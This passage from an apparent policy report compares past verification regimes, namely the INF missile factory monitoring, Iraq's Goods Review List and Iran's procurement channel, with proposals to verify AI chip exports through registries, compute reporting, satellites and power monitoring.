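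The hardest problem was that Votkinsk could still make larger missiles, which left the factory in closed containers. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to distinguish these missiles from banned ones. In early 1990 the Americans declared the scanner ready and insisted on scanning every departing missile. The Soviets resisted, and critics in the United States used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*.

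Missile production was easier to monitor than missile use because each missile had to leave a known factory through a known gate, after which a mobile launcher could carry it into a forest. Monitoring the gates could not detect missiles made at factories without monitors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. The disputed missile came from a design bureau in Yekaterinburg, so monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory would probably have missed it even if they had stayed.

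Advanced AI chips are also made in only a few places, so monitors at the packaging plants could check the entries in a chip registry as new chips left. But finding one of the missiles was enough to prove a violation, because they were illegal everywhere. AI chips are legal, and monitors at the plants would learn nothing about what buyers did with them.

### Iraq's Goods Review List

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with it. From 1996, the oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on civilian goods under UN supervision. The Council had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq's purchases. UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, found that more than 200 foreign suppliers had helped those programs before 1990 (UNMOVIC 2005). About 80 foreign bank branches were involved in the deals. According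 to another UNMOVIC history, Iraq's buyers also used false end-user certificates in the names of third parties.

At first a committee with a member from every country on the Security Council reviewed the contracts, and any member could delay a contract indefinitely. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth about $5 billion were on hold, most of them because of American objections. On May 14 the Council changed the procedure and adopted the Goods Review List, according to the UN. MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* describes it as a 332-page checklist of civilian goods with possible military uses. Goods that were not on the list no longer needed the committee's approval, so one member's objection could no longer hold them up.

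Suppose that in June 2002 a French company wanted to sell Iraq pumps and an electronic control system for a waterworks:

1. The French government sent the application to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which had ten working days to register it. If details were missing, the seller had 90 days to supply them before the application became inactive.
2. Experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA compared every item with the list.
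3. If they found nothing on it, the office approved the contract. If the control system was on the list, the office had to refer it to the committee. The seller could also use the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Reconsideration Procedures* to contest the experts' finding.
4. Inspectors hired by the UN confirmed at the border that the goods had arrived. Only then did the seller receive its money, from a UN account that held Iraq's oil revenue.
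5. UN staff in Iraq could later check whether the waterworks had the equipment.

The fifth step was weak when the new system began. From 1996, Iraq and the seller's government were supposed to notify the UN of sales of dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses), so that weapons inspectors could find the goods after delivery. But the inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Other UN observers stayed to check whether aid reached the population, which required different skills. RFE/RL (2002) reported that some experts hoped the reform would increase pressure on Iraq to readmit the inspectors.

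Council members kept arguing about the list. In December 2002 they voted 13 to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining, to change its biological, chemical and missile sections (UN 2002). The Council also asked for estimates of Iraq's normal use of certain chemicals and medicines. Hospitals need some atropine, for example, but a very large order could be meant to protect Iraqi soldiers from nerve gas used by their own side. BIS used similar reasoning in 2024 when it asked data centers how much computing power each use would require.

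The American-led invasion in March 2003 ended the system. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May and closed the program in November. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so sanctions and inspections together seem to have been more effective than their critics believed. It is much harder to say how much the review of individual contracts contributed. Iraq also bought goods outside the program. In January 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines despite the sanctions. An independent inquiry later found that more than 2,000 companies had paid Iraq about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks.

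Payment on arrival is probably the feature most worth copying. It gave the seller a reason to make sure the goods reached Iraq, but it gave the buyer no reason to use them properly afterwards. A chip license could provide that reason by requiring a deposit that the buyer gets back only after several successful inspections.

### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a procurement channel for nuclear and related dual-use goods. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return it could buy such goods legally if the Security Council approved each sale in advance. The channel opened in January 2016.

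If a Russian company wanted to sell a precision machine tool to an Iranian maker of car parts, an Iranian authority first had to certify the end use. The JCPOA Joint Commission (2016), the body that supervised the Iran nuclear deal, assigned this to Iran's atomic energy organization for goods meant for the nuclear program, and to another authority named by Iran for other civilian goods. Russia then submitted the proposed sale to the UN Security Council, which passed it to a working group of Iran, the European Union and the six powers that had negotiated with Iran.

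Members of the group had 20 working days to object, and could ask for ten more. If they recommended the sale, it went ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. After delivery, Iran had to let the Russian government check how the buyer was using the tool. For equipment designed specifically for nuclear work, Iran had to give the IAEA access. On paper, the seller's government therefore had a right to inspect without negotiating each visit.

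Few sellers used the channel. By July 2017, the UN Security Council had received 18 proposals and approved 12. Three were pending, and their sponsors had withdrawn the other three (UN Security Council 2017). A decision took 46 calendar days. The table shows the working group's figures for three half-year periods (UN 2016, 2017, 2018).

| Period | Proposals reviewed | Recommended | Withdrawn | Still under review |
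|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2016 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| First half of 2017 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| First half of 2018 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The proposals in each period came from only two or three countries. The figures include no formal refusals, although a government may have withdrawn a proposal because it expected one. Some sales were small, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* found that two of the early proposals were for equipment going to Iran only for an exhibition. On their own, the low numbers could mean that Iran was buying little, that banks and sellers feared American sanctions, or that some trade avoided the channel.

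The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, which made sales to Iran much riskier for any company that also did business with Americans. In 2019, an objection from one Security Council member blocked proposed updates to the published information on the deal's procurement channel (UN Security Council, 2019). By the second half of 2022, the channel was receiving no new proposals (UN, 2022). The Council was still receiving reports on the channel in 2024.

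In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back the earlier UN sanctions. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board that November treated six older resolutions as back in force. Iran and Russia rejected this, but they considered the deal's own resolution to have expired in October, so the channel had ended under either view.

The Iran channel's slow procedure would not necessarily be a problem for chips. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for China in only 21 applications, and the channel handled about 21 proposals in its first year and a half. A group that spent 46 days on each application would have had time to check whether New Matrix had an office. The channel also bound every country that might sell to Iran, so a buyer could not take a rejected order to another seller. BIS can control American chips wherever a company resells them, but it cannot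 control chips that China designs and makes itself.

### Consent, reciprocity and penalties

The arrangements differ most in why the inspected country agreed and what it got in return.

| Arrangement | Consent | Same duties for both sides? | Who inspects | Can inspectors count the items? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Treaty | Only partly, since nuclear powers choose what to open | IAEA | Fuel rods yes, liquids and powders no | Referral to the Security Council |
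| Chemical convention | Treaty | Yes | OPCW | Mostly no | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |
| 1987 missile treaty | Treaty | Yes | The rival | Yes | End of the treaty |
| Iraqi imports | Imposed by the UN | No | UN and IAEA | Mostly yes | No approval or no payment |
| Iranian imports | Negotiated deal | No, but Iran got sanctions relief | Seller's country or IAEA | Mostly yes | Return of sanctions |
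| American chips in China | China's approval for each visit | No | American officials | Yes | Fewer licenses, Entity List |

Chips are easier to count than the goods covered by these agreements, but American chip sales come with some of the weakest terms for inspectors' access. In return for access, China gets only the right to buy, which Beijing values less when it is trying to replace American chips. Iran's procurement channel had the same weakness after 2018, when sanctions relief became worth less and the Iranian government had less to lose by breaking the nuclear deal.

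Reciprocal inspections would give China something in return, but they would let Chinese officials into American data centers, which the United States might find as hard to accept as China finds American inspections of its own. A neutral agency would be easier to defend, because its inspectors could confirm that the chips were there without telling Washington everything they saw. The agency would still need the exporter's records, and BIS would have to accept its findings.

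### Proposals to inspect AI chips

Several researchers want to apply these methods to AI. Most of them aim beyond export control and want to verify limits that countries might agree on for the most powerful systems. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew on IAEA and OPCW practice and called their survey an initial step. There are also fewer precedents than there seem to be. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted over a dozen nuclear arms control agreements with verification rules, but only two major ones in other areas since the Second World War: the chemical convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has collapsed.

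The proposal closest to current export policy comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Twice a year, a cloud provider would report to BIS or an approved auditor how much computing it had supplied to each customer:

computing = peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds × number of chips

A customer who ran 100 H200s for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 10²³ operations. Unlike the November 2026 threshold, a count of operations reflects how long a customer uses the chips. But most of the figures come from the provider's logs, so an auditor would need an independent way to check them.

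A registry could track chips much as accounting tracks nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this comparison and considers a registry possible in the near term, but notes that meters built into chips still lack working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add inspections of chip factories and a documented chain of custody for parts. They also suggest shared export controls but doubt that these could last if a member later decided to break the agreement.

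Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose moving almost all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. They draw on the missile treaty and on nuclear safeguards, and expect the largest data centers to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Verifying smaller ones would depend more on enforcement by each government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisions trial inspections by an international agency, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. It notes that Soviet objections kept on-site inspections out of the first arms control agreements, which relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

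*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and seven included a registry of chip locations, but that undeclared chips received much less attention. Of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten thought further work would trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced.

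Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data center with at least 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Such a site needs about 10 megawatts of power and distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. A cluster of 758 H200s would therefore be well below the size that satellites can reliably find. The estimate rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

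*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes finding hidden chips through the electricity they use. An investigator would compare the power that a national grid supplies with the known demand and try to explain any difference. The method misses data centers with their own power plants, and it needs data that a government under suspicion may not share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that small secret sites may escape detection, but argues that monitoring declared chips is still useful because the largest sites would be declared.

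Koopmanschap and Barten did not address legal or political obstacles, how China and the United States would verify each other's enforcement, or what should happen after an inspector finds a violation. Export licensing has an advantage on the last point, since a government that still controls the supply can stop the next shipment without waiting for a rival's vote.
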